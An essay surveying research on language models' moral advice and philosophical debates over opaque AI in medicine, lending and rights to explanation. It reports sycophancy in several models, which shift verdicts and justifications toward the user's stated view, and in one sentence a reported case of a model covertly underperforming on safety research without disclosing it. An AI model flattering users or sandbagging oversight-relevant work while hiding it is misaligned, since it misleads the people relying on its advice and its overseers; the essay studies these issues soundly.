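None of the four models passed every test, but all of them ignored a remark about the weather and responded to new facts that mattered. In everyday dilemmas, these facts shifted their answers by as much as 0.66 points. For example, a user deciding whether to expose a resort's unethical practices might add that there is no wifi and only two hours left before leaving. A separate remark about the weather is probably easier to ignore than the mixed-in details that Kilov and colleagues used, so this result does not contradict theirs.

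Swapping the order of the two reasons reversed the advice in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. This happened mainly when the reasons came in separate messages, and the later reason usually had more influence. Giving the reasons together rather than separately reversed the advice in 10% to 24% of cases. The researchers did not repeat each conversation to measure random variation, so it may explain some of these reversals, but it would not consistently favour the later reason.

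The user's opinion had a smaller effect. When the user began by saying what they thought they should do, the Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro moved towards that view by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Some shifts were as large as 1.5 points, enough to turn a clear no into a yes. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. It was also the least responsive to new facts, and in dilemmas about risky actions by AI agents, its verdicts hardly moved when a new fact favoured acting. This resistance to new facts could be sensible caution, or a general rigidity that also happens to stop the model from shifting towards the user's opinion.

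Tennant and colleagues call the effect of the user's opinion moral deliberative sycophancy, because the models adjusted their justifications as well as their verdicts. The models used more language defending the user's preferred option after the user had stated a view. A test such as *MoReBench*, which scores one answer at a time, cannot detect this. The answer may contain good reasons, and only a second conversation would show that the model could give equally good reasons for the opposite advice.

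These percentages may not apply to the stronger models that companies have since released. The method would still apply, because it does not depend on agreement about the right answer.

### Kidney patients and the missing coin toss

A stable verdict can still reflect the wrong priorities. *Who Gets the Kidney?* compares nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with people who had answered the same questions. In one experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The researchers gave each model 14 choices between two patients and repeated the set 60 times.

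Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependants, whereas most people preferred those with more. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models preferred the patient with more dependants when nothing else differed, but departed from human choices when age or drinking differed too. These three models seemed to share the human preference without giving it the same priority over other values.

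The models were also more one-sided than people. Across the 14 choices, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.2% for Llama 3.3. This comparison is a little unfair because it compares many people with one model that answers repeatedly, and one person who answered 60 times would probably be more consistent than 60 people. A fairer comparison is an experiment that allowed a third answer, such as tossing a coin, which people sometimes chose and the models rarely did.

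A doctor would want to know when a choice between two patients is close. Chatbots that always pick one patient do not show this, however good their reasons are. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models agree with people and express indecision more often, although they still did not match human uncertainty. This improvement does not establish competence, since the models could have learned when people hesitate without learning their reasons for hesitating.

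### Do the reasons produce the verdict?

*MoReBench* includes a direct test of whether a model's written reasoning affects its verdict. The researchers used 30 dilemmas for which experts had written arguments on both sides. Three models, including GPT-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, first wrote their own thinking traces and then chose an action. The researchers then replaced each trace with an expert's argument and had the model choose again.

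The models changed their original choice in 80.7% to 92.3% of cases, depending on the model, when the expert's argument supported the other action, but in only 1.3% to 9.6% when it supported the original choice. The text in the trace therefore has a strong influence on the verdict. On these dilemmas, at least, the models had not settled on an answer regardless of the trace.

The test shows that a model follows an argument that someone else has put in its trace, whichever side the argument takes. It provides less evidence about where a model's own reasons come from. A model might still write an argument to suit the user, or because of the order in which it read the facts, and then follow that argument to a verdict. This is a realistic possibility, since thinking traces in general often omit a hint that changed the answer.

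In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason about 1,200 moral scenarios in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five moral theories, such as Kant's theory of duty and the utilitarian view that the best act is the one with the best consequences. The leading theory changed from one step to the next 55.4% to 57.7% of the time, and it stayed the same throughout in only about one reasoning trace in six.

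Models may switch between moral theories for reasons other than picking whichever argument is convenient. In the third step, they were instructed to evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives. Because 100 points were divided among five theories and the leading one typically got only about 35, a small shift in emphasis could count as a switch. Human annotators judged 94.4% of the switches they saw to be logically justified, although the automated scorer found that most lacked an explicit justification. In a separate experiment, restricting six OpenAI models to a single theory reduced their accuracy on moral benchmarks from 60.8% to 53.4%. People also consider both duties and consequences when they think about a hard choice.

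The models were easier to persuade when their reasoning had switched theories, but they usually reported a change of judgement even without a switch. The researchers challenged 40 traces with three kinds of persuasive message, such as an appeal to authority. The models reported a change in 88.3% of attempts when the original trace had switched theories, and in 68.3% when it had not.

Huang and colleagues also trained probes to predict the mix of theories from the two open models' internal activity at the end of each step. The probes' error was 17% to 22% lower than that of a guess based only on the step number, so the activity contained some information about the kind of argument the model had written. That information may have been only about vocabulary, such as the words "duty" and "rights", and need not have affected the verdict.

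The researchers added a pattern to the models' activity while they were writing, then compared the accuracy of traces that kept to one theory with that of traces that switched. With the pattern added, the advantage of consistent traces grew from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen2.5-72B but fell from 1.3 points to slightly below zero in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers compressed the models only for the runs with the added pattern, and compression alone could have changed the results. So far, this work has not identified an internal moral consideration that reliably controls a verdict.

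### Lofty reasons and ordinary choices

A mismatch between the reasons and the choice would be more direct evidence of imitation. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for such a mismatch using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. People reason about punishment and self-interest at the lowest stages, law and social order at stage 4, and abstract principles such as human rights at stages 5 and 6. The researchers collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including one in which Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife.

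Of the models' answers, 86% were at stage 5 or 6, whereas about half of human answers are typically at stage 4. The models gave answers at nearly the same stage whatever the dilemma. Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", in which training teaches a model to talk like a mature moral thinker but not to reason like one.

High-minded language is weak evidence that a model reached a moral verdict for the reasons it gives. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people approve of, and people tend to approve of talk about dignity and rights. As Kasat and colleagues acknowledge, the top stages of moral reasoning closely resemble the goals of that training, so using high-stage answers as evidence risks being circular. The judges that assigned the stages were also language models with similar training.

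Comparing the models' reasons with their choices is more informative. For most models the two broadly agreed, with a correlation-like measure of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, including GPT-oss-120b and Llama 4 Scout, repeatedly gave reasons from Kohlberg's stages 5 or 6 for choices that fitted stages 3 or 4 better. The gap was smallest in large models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek R1. This comparison depends on assigning a stage to each choice, which is questionable because Kohlberg's method classified the reasons people gave, and someone can defend either stealing the drug or leaving it with reasons from almost any stage.

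What a model does can also differ from what it reports in settings other than dilemmas. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing this, and that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts.

### Why the evidence points different ways

These studies seem to conflict because they examine different steps between a situation and a verdict. Swapping the traces shows that written reasons affect the verdict, and reordering the facts shows that something irrelevant affects it too. Both effects can occur in the same conversation. If a user mentions the danger to customers last, a model may write a trace that focuses on that danger and recommend reporting the colleague on that basis. If the user instead mentions the colleague's sick child last, the trace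 may focus on mercy. In both cases the verdict follows from the stated reasons, but the order of the messages influenced which reasons the model gave.

GPT-oss-120b's results depended heavily on the test. It nearly always followed the expert's argument in the swap test, yet it had one of the largest gaps between reasons and choices in the study by Kasat and colleagues. It may follow a specific argument about the case more closely than the general principles it tends to mention.

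The dilemmas also differ in difficulty. Verdicts on the Reddit posts were stable when the other person was clearly at fault, but far less stable when no one or everyone was at fault. *MoReBench* uses cases chosen to have defensible arguments on both sides, so a good argument should change the answer more often there than in a clear case. A model that often reverses its verdict on such dilemmas would not necessarily be easy to talk into something plainly wrong.

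The models tested in 2025 and 2026 seem to have been partly competent. They responded to relevant facts, and the reasons they wrote were usually related to their verdicts. But they also responded to the order of the facts, the format of the question and sometimes the user's wishes, and their reasons could look equally good whether or not these influences had affected the verdict. A stronger test would change one morally relevant fact at a time and check whether the reasons and the verdict both change as they should. Kasat and colleagues suggest another test, which uses pairs of dilemmas in which the answer that sounds most principled is wrong. A model that only imitates moral language would probably choose that answer too often.

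### People rationalise too

People would also fail many of these tests. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* describes human moral judgement as fundamentally intuitive and driven by emotion. It takes its method from research on moral dumbfounding, in which people strongly condemn a harmless act that breaks a taboo, such as eating a pet that has already died. They often cannot find a reason that holds up under questioning but keep their verdict anyway. If people's reasons can come after their verdicts, it may seem unfair to expect more of a chatbot.

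This is a good objection to any test without a human comparison. Neither the Reddit study nor the simulated conversations measured how often people would change their verdicts under the same conditions. Keswani and colleagues found that people changed 6% to 20% of their answers about kidney patients even when the questions were not reworded, so the models' reversal rates of 13% to 22% are not obviously worse than human ones. Kilov and colleagues did include people, and their result is more damaging because several models performed worse than ordinary people.

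But the objection only shows that people and models can have the same fault. If a doctor ranked patients differently depending on which file was on top of the pile, the hospital would not excuse it just because judges and teachers do similar things. It would shuffle the files, or have a second doctor read them in a different order and rank the patients again. A verdict should depend on the relevant facts, and this standard applies to doctors too, even though no doctor always meets it.

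There are also reasons to hold a model to a higher standard than a person. A doctor's bias affects that doctor's patients, and a colleague with a different bias may correct it. A popular chatbot advises millions of people, so a bias towards whatever they mentioned last would affect all of them in the same way. A model is also easier to test, because researchers can rerun a conversation with one fact changed and no memory of the first attempt, which they cannot do with a person.

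The objection does rule out demanding perfect self-knowledge. People don't expect a friend who advises against reporting a colleague to list every influence on that advice, including a bad experience with a former boss. They do expect the friend to reconsider on learning that the colleague has been faking safety checks, but not just because the same facts were presented in a different order. It is reasonable to expect both from a chatbot, and researchers can test for both without first settling whether it understands morality.

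## When is it acceptable to rely on a model that nobody can explain?

Suppose the hospital's model for ranking kidney patients has done well in every test, and its rankings stay the same when someone shuffles the files. The doctors still cannot say how it weighs one patient against another, and they have reason to doubt explanations from LIME or SHAP. Some philosophers think good test results are enough to justify relying on such a model. Others would also want a moral defence of its decisions, or would not use opaque models for any decision that could harm someone.

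### Medicines that nobody fully understands

Paracetamol has relieved pain for decades, although researchers still do not fully understand how it works. Babic and colleagues use it as an example of trust without understanding. Citing the philosopher Alex John London, they put this trust down to clinical trials and the institutions behind them. The same reasoning can support an opaque model:

- Doctors may rely on a drug that has done well in careful trials, even if nobody knows how it works.
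- Careful tests can show that a model does a particular task well, just as trials can for a drug.
- Doctors may therefore rely on the model for that task, even if nobody can explain it.

Medical history supports the first premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone worked out how it works. A convincing explanation can also mislead doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could because they believed this would stop it from coming back, and trials eventually proved them wrong. Rejecting an accurate model can also harm patients. If an opaque model misses 5 of every 100 tumours and a readable one misses 9, a hospital that insists on the readable model will miss four more tumours in every 100.

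Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a view they call computational reliabilism, which holds that a doctor can justifiably believe a model's output without understanding the model, given good evidence that its outputs are usually correct. Such evidence can include tests on known cases and a record of past successes and failures.

Durán and Jongsma do not conclude that a doctor may act on a model's output just because the model is reliable. A model might correctly predict that a kidney would give patient A 12 more years and patient B 10, but the doctor would still have to decide whether two extra years matter more than B's four dependants. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) stress this difference between believing an output and acting on it, and add that the two are not always easy to separate in medicine.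 Commentators also doubted that reliability is enough for trust. Durán and Jongsma list this worry among the most prominent in *Response to our reviewers*.

The second premise is the weak one. A trial needs an outcome that researchers can measure, such as how many patients still have a headache, and they have no way to measure how many kidneys went to the right person. The hospital could instead measure how often the model agrees with a committee of doctors. Suppose they agree on 95 of 100 choices between two patients. If the committee was right 80 times, the model was right between 75 and 85 times. But nobody knows how often the committee was right, so the 95% measures only how well the model imitates the committee.

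The hospital could avoid this problem by testing the ranker on something measurable, such as years of life gained. But it would then have decided that years of life are what matters, and no test could show whether that decision was right. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that allocated extra care to American patients, using expected medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. Such a program can predict spending very well and still miss sick patients on whom the health system has spent little.

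Even when researchers can check a prediction, it may be reliable for one purpose and dangerous for another. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The rating was correct because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have put those patients in danger. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

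A supporter of the reliability argument could reply that hospitals should use a model only for decisions it has been tested on. That rule would also have prevented the harm if everyone had followed it. But in a busy hospital, doctors who trust a score for one purpose can easily start using it for another.

For moral choices, consistency tests such as shuffling the files can expose some faults. Passing them does much less to show that a model's choices are morally sound, since a model that always favoured the richer patient would also pass.

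### Which decisions need an explanation?

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) argues that the need for an explanation depends on whether a particular decision could do harm, not on who or what makes it. For example, a girl who hits her brother owes her parent an explanation, but she can just shrug if asked why she suddenly started to dance. Robbins thinks it is as odd to require AI in general to be explicable as it would be to require this of children in general.

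Many useful decisions pass this test. A bank's fraud detector can block a card without giving reasons, because the customer can confirm the purchase. Robbins also describes software that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and it was about 30 seconds faster. If it misses a case, the operator might have missed it anyway. But operators could start to assume that nothing is wrong whenever the software gives no alert, a worry that Robbins credits to Seumas Miller. A fair trial would therefore compare operators who have the software with operators who don't.

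Robbins argues that people who can judge a model's explanation for a harmful decision did not need machine learning to make that decision. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and lists the factors behind the refusal. To check whether those factors are acceptable, someone needs a list of acceptable considerations, which would include debt relative to savings but not the applicant's height. Anyone who has such a list could write it into an ordinary program. Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that needs an explanation.

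A list of acceptable considerations is not enough to write the program because, as Babic and colleagues reply, people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to judge applicants only on their college grades and admission test scores, and still need data to find the combination that best identifies talented students. The four-factor survival score for American kidney patients is a real example, because its weights came from the records of past recipients.

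This reply supports using machine learning, but not necessarily opaque models. If a hospital already knows which considerations are acceptable and needs only their weights, it can first try a readable model, such as a formula with four learned weights that fits on one page. Data can supply weights for a prediction, but not for a trade-off between waiting time and years of life.

Robbins also overlooks considerations that are easy to name but hard to detect. Damage to a donor kidney is plainly relevant, but nobody could write rules for recognising it from the pixels of a biopsy image. A neural network might learn to do this, and specialists could check its readings. A published formula could then combine the reading with waiting time and the other factors. The hospital would use an opaque model only for a question whose answer can be checked.

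Robbins does see another use for explanations. If a diagnostic model relied on a patient's exact eye colour, doctors would not know at first whether that was a mistake or a discovery. They could investigate, and add eye colour to the list if it turned out to matter. An explanation can therefore be valuable before anyone knows how to judge it, but it cannot justify a diagnosis until someone has investigated.

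### A good defence of the decision

Babic and colleagues agree that some decisions call for reasons, especially those that distribute scarce medical care. But they think people can supply these reasons, which need not match what produced the model's output. A rejected patient mainly needs to know whether the decision was right, which depends on normative reasons such as need, the chance of success and fairness. They would trust a model without an explanation if it is reliable and people can give an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms.

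Two cases show how an explanation of a model can leave the moral question unanswered. Researchers at Stanford trained a neural network on medical records to predict whether patients would die in the next 3 to 12 months. Even with a perfect account of the calculation, a doctor would not know whether to share the forecast, since that depends on the patient's dignity and autonomy and on how the news would affect the rest of their life. When a model allocates organs, one of the main questions is whether the resulting pattern is fair, and a description of the computation does not settle that either.

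They compare this with an appeals court. In many American federal appeals, the higher court accepts the trial court's factual findings and looks for legal errors in the decision. Even if the appeal judges suspect that a former prosecutor on the trial bench favours the police, they review the quality of the reasons in the written opinion and do not try to discover what really motivated the judge.

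The earlier example of the ranker can test the claim that people can justify a model's output without knowing what it was based on. The ranker relies on postcodes, but a doctor defends its rankings by pointing to waiting time. Suppose that it favours the north of the city, and that every northern patient currently happens to have waited longer than every southern one, so the defence is always true. If a good defence were enough, the hospital would have no reason to worry about the ranker.

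Then a southern patient who has waited seven years transfers from another hospital, and the ranker puts them last. The earlier rankings were defensible only by luck, and anyone who knew about the postcodes could have predicted the failure. Robbins makes a similar point about a chess player who chooses a move because it makes the board look balanced. The move may be the best available, but nobody should ask that player for advice on the next one.

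Babic and colleagues could answer that they also require reliability, and that this model was not reliable. So suppose the coincidence always holds, and that the ranker uses race rather than postcode. Every ranking remains defensible for as long as the hospital uses the model. Many people would still object, and Babic and colleagues write that a society may hold that race should never enter the calculation, regardless of the consequences. But that rule concerns how the ranker works, so the hospital cannot show that it has followed the rule by looking only at who received the kidneys.

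The comparison with the court has the same limit. In a footnote, Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal, however good the written opinion was. So appeal judges care about what influenced the trial judge, at least when there is evidence that the influence was forbidden.

Their position needs only a modest amendment. A justification can omit a full explanation of the model, but it must also include evidence that forbidden factors did not influence the result. This evidence is often easier to get than an explanation, because the hospital can rerun the ranker with the forbidden factor and its likely proxies changed. If the supplier will not let anyone run these tests, the hospital cannot honestly offer the justification.

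The court also differs from the ranker in that a trial judge writes an opinion, whereas someone at the hospital has to write a justification for the ranker's output afterwards. Babic and colleagues recognise that people can invent justifications, but they value justifications partly because critics can check a stated reason.

In a hypothetical flu outbreak, a clinic says it treats the sickest patients first, and it turns away Black patients four times as often as white ones. Critics could ask whether the white patients really were sicker or whether the clinic had failed to recognise illness in the Black patients. The clinic's justification would hold if the white patients were sicker, but might well fail if it had overlooked illness in the Black patients. A clinic that gave no reason would be harder to challenge, so a justification has some value even when nobody can verify what determined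 the model's output.

### Are people any easier to explain?

The usual alternative to a model is human judgement, which is opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people hold machines to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent humans are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in two premises:

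- Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
- If so, the worry that they should be more transparent is mistaken.

Zerilli and colleagues want machines to explain their decisions as people do, by naming the factors that mattered and leaving out the workings of the brain or the program.

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) attacks the first premise by looking at what people do after they give a reason. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other picture and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Defenders of the double standard argument cite this as evidence that human explanations are no better than a machine's.

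But when participants later chose between the same two faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended. Strandberg and colleagues ran a similar experiment with political opinions, and the change lasted at least a week, especially among people who had given reasons for the opinion they did not originally hold. A reason can therefore be false when someone gives it and still influence what they do next.

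Other people also help to hold decision-makers to the reasons they give. If a recruiter says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with even less, colleagues will call her inconsistent, which she has an incentive to avoid. A method like LIME has no such effect on the model it describes. In an example from Peters, an explanation cites a prisoner's age when the model relied on ethnicity. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices, whereas a judge who cited age would be under some pressure to start relying on it.

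This difference is real, but it doesn't help the applicant whom the recruiter rejected for a reason other than the one she gave. That applicant has still received a false explanation, and only later applicants benefit from the recruiter's consistency. Peters also knew of no study that had compared how well human reasons and machine explanations predict later decisions. The difference is less clear for language models, because their written reasons can affect their verdicts, as the swapped traces in *MoReBench* showed. Still, a chatbot can give a principle as its reason in one conversation and ignore it in another without embarrassment.

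Hill argues that even if people and models were equally transparent, that would not make them equally safe. Human thinking is opaque in ways that vary little from person to person, and people have had a long time to get used to them. Models learn from different data, have different goals and change quickly, so they may hide new kinds of discrimination as well as the old ones. Hill also mentions the fear that an advanced AI might carry out its instructions in a way that destroys humanity, though the argument does not depend on it.

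If unfamiliarity is the problem, experience can reduce it. A model that has stayed the same for ten years, in hospitals that recorded its mistakes, deserves less suspicion than one that its developer updated last week. Hill seems to accept this, since the paper allows that the difference might disappear if AI were as stable and predictable as people. Few current models are likely to qualify, because developers replace them often.

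Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give a different reason for a double standard. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, crashed and killed all 189 people on board. Its stability software relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned and sent the wrong angle, the software pushed the nose down. Explaining this in human terms, by saying that the software believed the plane was climbing too steeply, would be accurate but almost useless. Investigators needed to know that one faulty sensor could have this effect, because engineers can change a design like that.

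They argue that people are more responsible for machines than for other people, because they can inspect and redesign a machine in ways they cannot with a doctor's brain. This supports a duty to give engineers and investigators access to a model's design, but it does not show that the doctor treating the patient needs the same information. Engineers could also examine and understand the stability software, whereas an investigator may learn very little from the full design of a large neural network.

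They add that some networks may have no humanlike reasons to report. Imagine an image classifier that relies on a combination of pixel values such as

*x*₁⁷ × (1/*x*₂³) × *x*₄ × ∛*x*₅.

This quantity may help the classifier recognise dogs, but it doesn't correspond to any ordinary belief about them. A second program could describe it in words, but nobody could be sure the description was accurate. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that only a technical explanation is available for such a model. A hospital that uses one should not promise patients reasons it cannot give.

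### Matching the requirement to the decision

Most of these arguments allow opacity in some cases but not others, so it makes sense to ask for more transparency as the danger grows. *An ethical intuitionist account of transparency of algorithms and its gradations* (Hayes, 2020) treats transparency as a duty that other duties can outweigh but never cancel. Transparency depends on whether information about a system exists, whether people can find, get and understand it, and whether it is relevant to what they want to know. A system can therefore be more or less transparent, and more transparent to some people than to others.

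The police might refuse to tell a journalist what makes their number-plate cameras fail, because a fleeing criminal could use the answer. A defendant who asks what went into a risk score has a stronger claim, since a mistaken score could lead to a longer prison sentence. To settle such conflicts, Hayes asks which option avoids treating someone merely as a means to other people's ends. A refusal does not harm the journalist, but it may leave the defendant unable to defend themselves.

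In Hayes's scheme, developers should normally disclose at least what data they used, how they tested for bias, what they intended and how well the system performs. If they have good reason to keep details from the public, an independent expert body should inspect the system and report on it, with enough power to act on what it finds. The strictest requirement is for systems that could cause serious harm, which must be able to give reasons for their decisions. If nobody can make such a system do this, nobody should build or use it for that purpose.

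The strictest requirement is hard to apply in medicine, where almost everything carries a risk of serious harm. Read literally, it would forbid an opaque model that finds more tumours than any doctor, even though patients would be in greater danger without it. Robbins would allow a program that detects cancerous moles because a positive result leads only to a biopsy, but a false negative could kill someone. A better rule would compare the harm from using the model with the harm from the best available alternative.

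Babic and colleagues vary their requirement for justification with the kind of decision. They would not expect a justification for each trade a financial algorithm makes, but they think individuals may have a right to one for decisions about scarce medical care. For decisions in between, people could apply for a justification, much as they can appeal against a court ruling.

A regulator could go further and set a minimum level of interpretability for each use. A fraud detector might need only published error rates, while a model that ranks patients for kidney transplants would need a readable rule for weighing them. Nobody can yet fully trace how a chatbot that gives moral advice reaches its answers, so its minimum would have to rest mostly on behaviour, such as whether its advice changes only when the relevant facts do. The company could add to this evidence through partial transparency,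 for example by publishing the principles it trained the chatbot to follow and letting inspectors read its thinking traces. Choosing where to set each minimum is difficult, and behavioural tests alone cannot show that a chatbot has the right values.

### Three cases

Six considerations come up repeatedly in these arguments. The table shows how they apply to a forecast of death, a ranking of kidney patients, and a chatbot's advice on whether to report a colleague.

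| Opacity is easier to accept if | Forecast of death | Kidney ranking | Chatbot's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stakes are low | No, if it affects treatment | No | Sometimes |
| People can reverse the decision | Partly: a care plan can change, but a patient cannot unhear a forecast | No | Yes, until the user acts |
| Someone can check the output against the facts | Yes | Only predictions such as survival | Only factual claims in the advice |
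| People agree on the values involved | Mostly, for the forecast itself | No | Often not |
| There is no good alternative that people can understand | Depends on how well doctors and readable models do | No: a published formula exists | No: the user can ask other people |
| Those affected can challenge the result | Yes, with a second opinion | Only with difficulty | Yes for the user, but not for the colleague |

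Counting the answers would be misleading, because some matter more than others in a given case. A chance to appeal is very useful to someone whose bank has blocked their card, but much less useful to a patient after the kidney they needed has gone to someone else.

The forecast of death is the best candidate for an opaque model. The hospital can compare the model's forecasts with what later happened to its own patients, and check whether doctors or a readable model would have done as well. If the opaque model is clearly better, it seems acceptable to use it to remind a doctor to discuss palliative care, but withdrawing treatment because of a high score would not be acceptable. As with the pneumonia patients, the forecast is based on patients receiving the usual care, so it cannot show what would happen if the hospital changed that care. The model's accuracy also does not settle whether to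 tell the patient about the forecast.

A hospital should not use an opaque model to rank kidney patients while a published formula is available. If the model would save more years of life because it predicts survival better, the hospital can put those predictions into the formula and keep most of the benefit. It would lose only whatever came from the model's hidden way of trading years of life against waiting time or other claims. Since people disagree about those trade-offs, nobody could show that the hidden weights were an improvement. The hospital would still need to check the survival predictions for each group of patients, because a public formula can produce unfair results from biased inputs.

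The chatbot's advice is harder to check, but the user can ignore it. If the chatbot says that customers could get hurt, or asks whether the colleague has had a chance to explain, the user can judge these points without knowing how the chatbot produced them. Relying on a verdict without reasons is riskier, because there is no record of correct moral answers to check the chatbot's accuracy against.

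An employer who used the same chatbot to decide whether to discipline the colleague would need much stronger grounds for relying on it than the person who only wanted advice. The colleague could lose their job because of a conversation they never saw and cannot question, and the employer could have carried out an ordinary investigation instead.

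## What explanation is owed to the person a decision is about?

A refused patient or loan applicant has to live with the decision, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for advice can ignore the answer. Suppose two people are turned down and neither knows why. The first is a man who has been on dialysis for five years, but the hospital's record shows two because a clerk typed the wrong start date. The hospital's model ranks a patient with four years on dialysis above him, and that patient gets the next suitable kidney. The second is a self-employed gardener who applies for a loan to buy a van. She earns nearly all her income between March and October, and the bank refuses her because its model compares the repayments with her income in her three poorest months.

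The hospital and the bank could each give four kinds of explanation.

| Kind of explanation | To the patient | To the gardener |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Years on dialysis and expected benefit count most | Applicants must be able to afford the repayments in their three poorest months |
| Reasons in this case | You have two years on dialysis, and the recipient had four | You earned too little from December to February |
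| Counterfactual | With three more years on dialysis, you would have come first | We would have approved a loan half the size |
| Justification | Dialysis harms people over time, and those who have waited longest have a fair claim | People with some very poor months miss more repayments |

The patient knows when his dialysis began, so he would notice the error if he read the reasons for the decision in his case. He would not find it by reading the general rule. The gardener's record is correct, but she objects to the rule, so she needs the rule and its justification. She could then reply that she saves her summer earnings for the winter.

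### Knowing the rules

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases such a right on informed self-advocacy, her term for the ability to tell decision-makers what one wants, plan around their rules, and hold them to account for mistakes. In 2009, Washington, D.C., began evaluating its teachers with a complex, proprietary model. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why, and Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

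Vredenburgh argues that an interest grounds a right if it is weighty, widespread and under threat, if the right protects it better than the alternatives, and if nobody could reasonably reject the burden the right imposes. She thinks the interest in self-advocacy passes this test in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and where some people have power over others. Her argument applies equally to human bureaucracies, since they can be as opaque as algorithms.

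She defends a right to know the general rule, the main reasons for it, and some account of how to satisfy it. This right does not usually cover the decision-maker's reasons in a particular case. Her best example is an Australian program that looked for welfare overpayments by averaging each person's yearly income across fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and claimed benefits only in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct their debt notices without learning anything more about their own cases. The gardener could do the same with her bank's rule, although the bank makes the opposite mistake and ignores her good months.

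The rule alone does not help the patient, but Vredenburgh also wants institutions to provide experts free of charge. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. A caseworker at the hospital could go through the patient's file with him and find the wrong date.

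Most people rejected for a job after taking a test need the employer's reasons for using the test, as well as any evidence of unfair treatment. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 that required personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family, and without the employer's reasons they would not know what the score was supposed to measure or whether it had anything to do with the job.

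Vredenburgh is less convincing on how burdensome explanations are to provide. She relies on software that can easily produce a simple version of a complex model, but popular explanation methods often fail to predict how a model would respond to a change. She accepts that a false explanation is useless or harmful, so providing a true one may require giving up an opaque model. She is willing to do that when the stakes are high and the decision distributes harms or entitlements, but she allows vaguer explanations for benefits. A kidney does not fit neatly into either group, because the patient is entitled to a fair chance of one but not to any particular organ.

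In the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz make a more general objection. An explanation helps with self-advocacy only if it is true and someone can check it independently. They argue that these two demands conflict with making accurate decisions when people have to discover the right criteria as they go along. For instance, an editor may recognise a promising writer long before she can say what makes the writer promising, and she would probably choose worse writers if she followed a rule she could state in advance. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot by itself justify a general right to an explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may require a full explanation in particular cases.

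Their objection is strong for publishing and some kinds of hiring. It is weaker for allocating kidneys, since a hospital ought to decide which factors count before it ranks patients. Lending falls in between, because a bank learns from its records which habits predict missed repayments but can still tell the gardener which ones it has decided to use.

### Planning a life

Self-advocacy includes planning, and Vaassen (2022) argues in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that opacity is a moral problem even if all it does is interfere with planning. He imagines that every application for a government job goes through a program called GOV-1. The program is fair, people trust it, and it picks better candidates than any human panel. Anyone it rejects can ask for a second assessment. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire, so a student who hopes for a government career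 cannot tell whether to work for higher grades, go abroad for a year or stay in the student union.

On Vaassen's account, a system is transparent to people to the extent that they can grasp what causes its outputs, which mostly means knowing how changes in the input would change the result. They don't need technical details, such as the fact that one numbered node in a network activated another, which would be useless to an applicant. They also don't need to know every pattern. If a Twitter handle without numbers raised the chances of a few unusual candidates by 0.02%, nobody could use that to plan their life. But everyone should know if a degree is nearly always necessary.

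Counterfactuals suit this argument best, provided people get them before they apply. If the gardener had known about the three-month test, she could have taken winter work, asked for a smaller loan or gone to a bank with a different rule. Like Rudin, Vaassen doubts that one counterfactual will suit every applicant, so he wants people to have several realistic options.

The patient can do little to change his rank, so he gains less from a counterfactual. But Vaassen also values explanations because they help people predict what will happen. If the patient knew that kidneys usually went to people with at least four years on dialysis, he could decide whether to ask his sister to donate one of hers and whether to turn down a job in another city.

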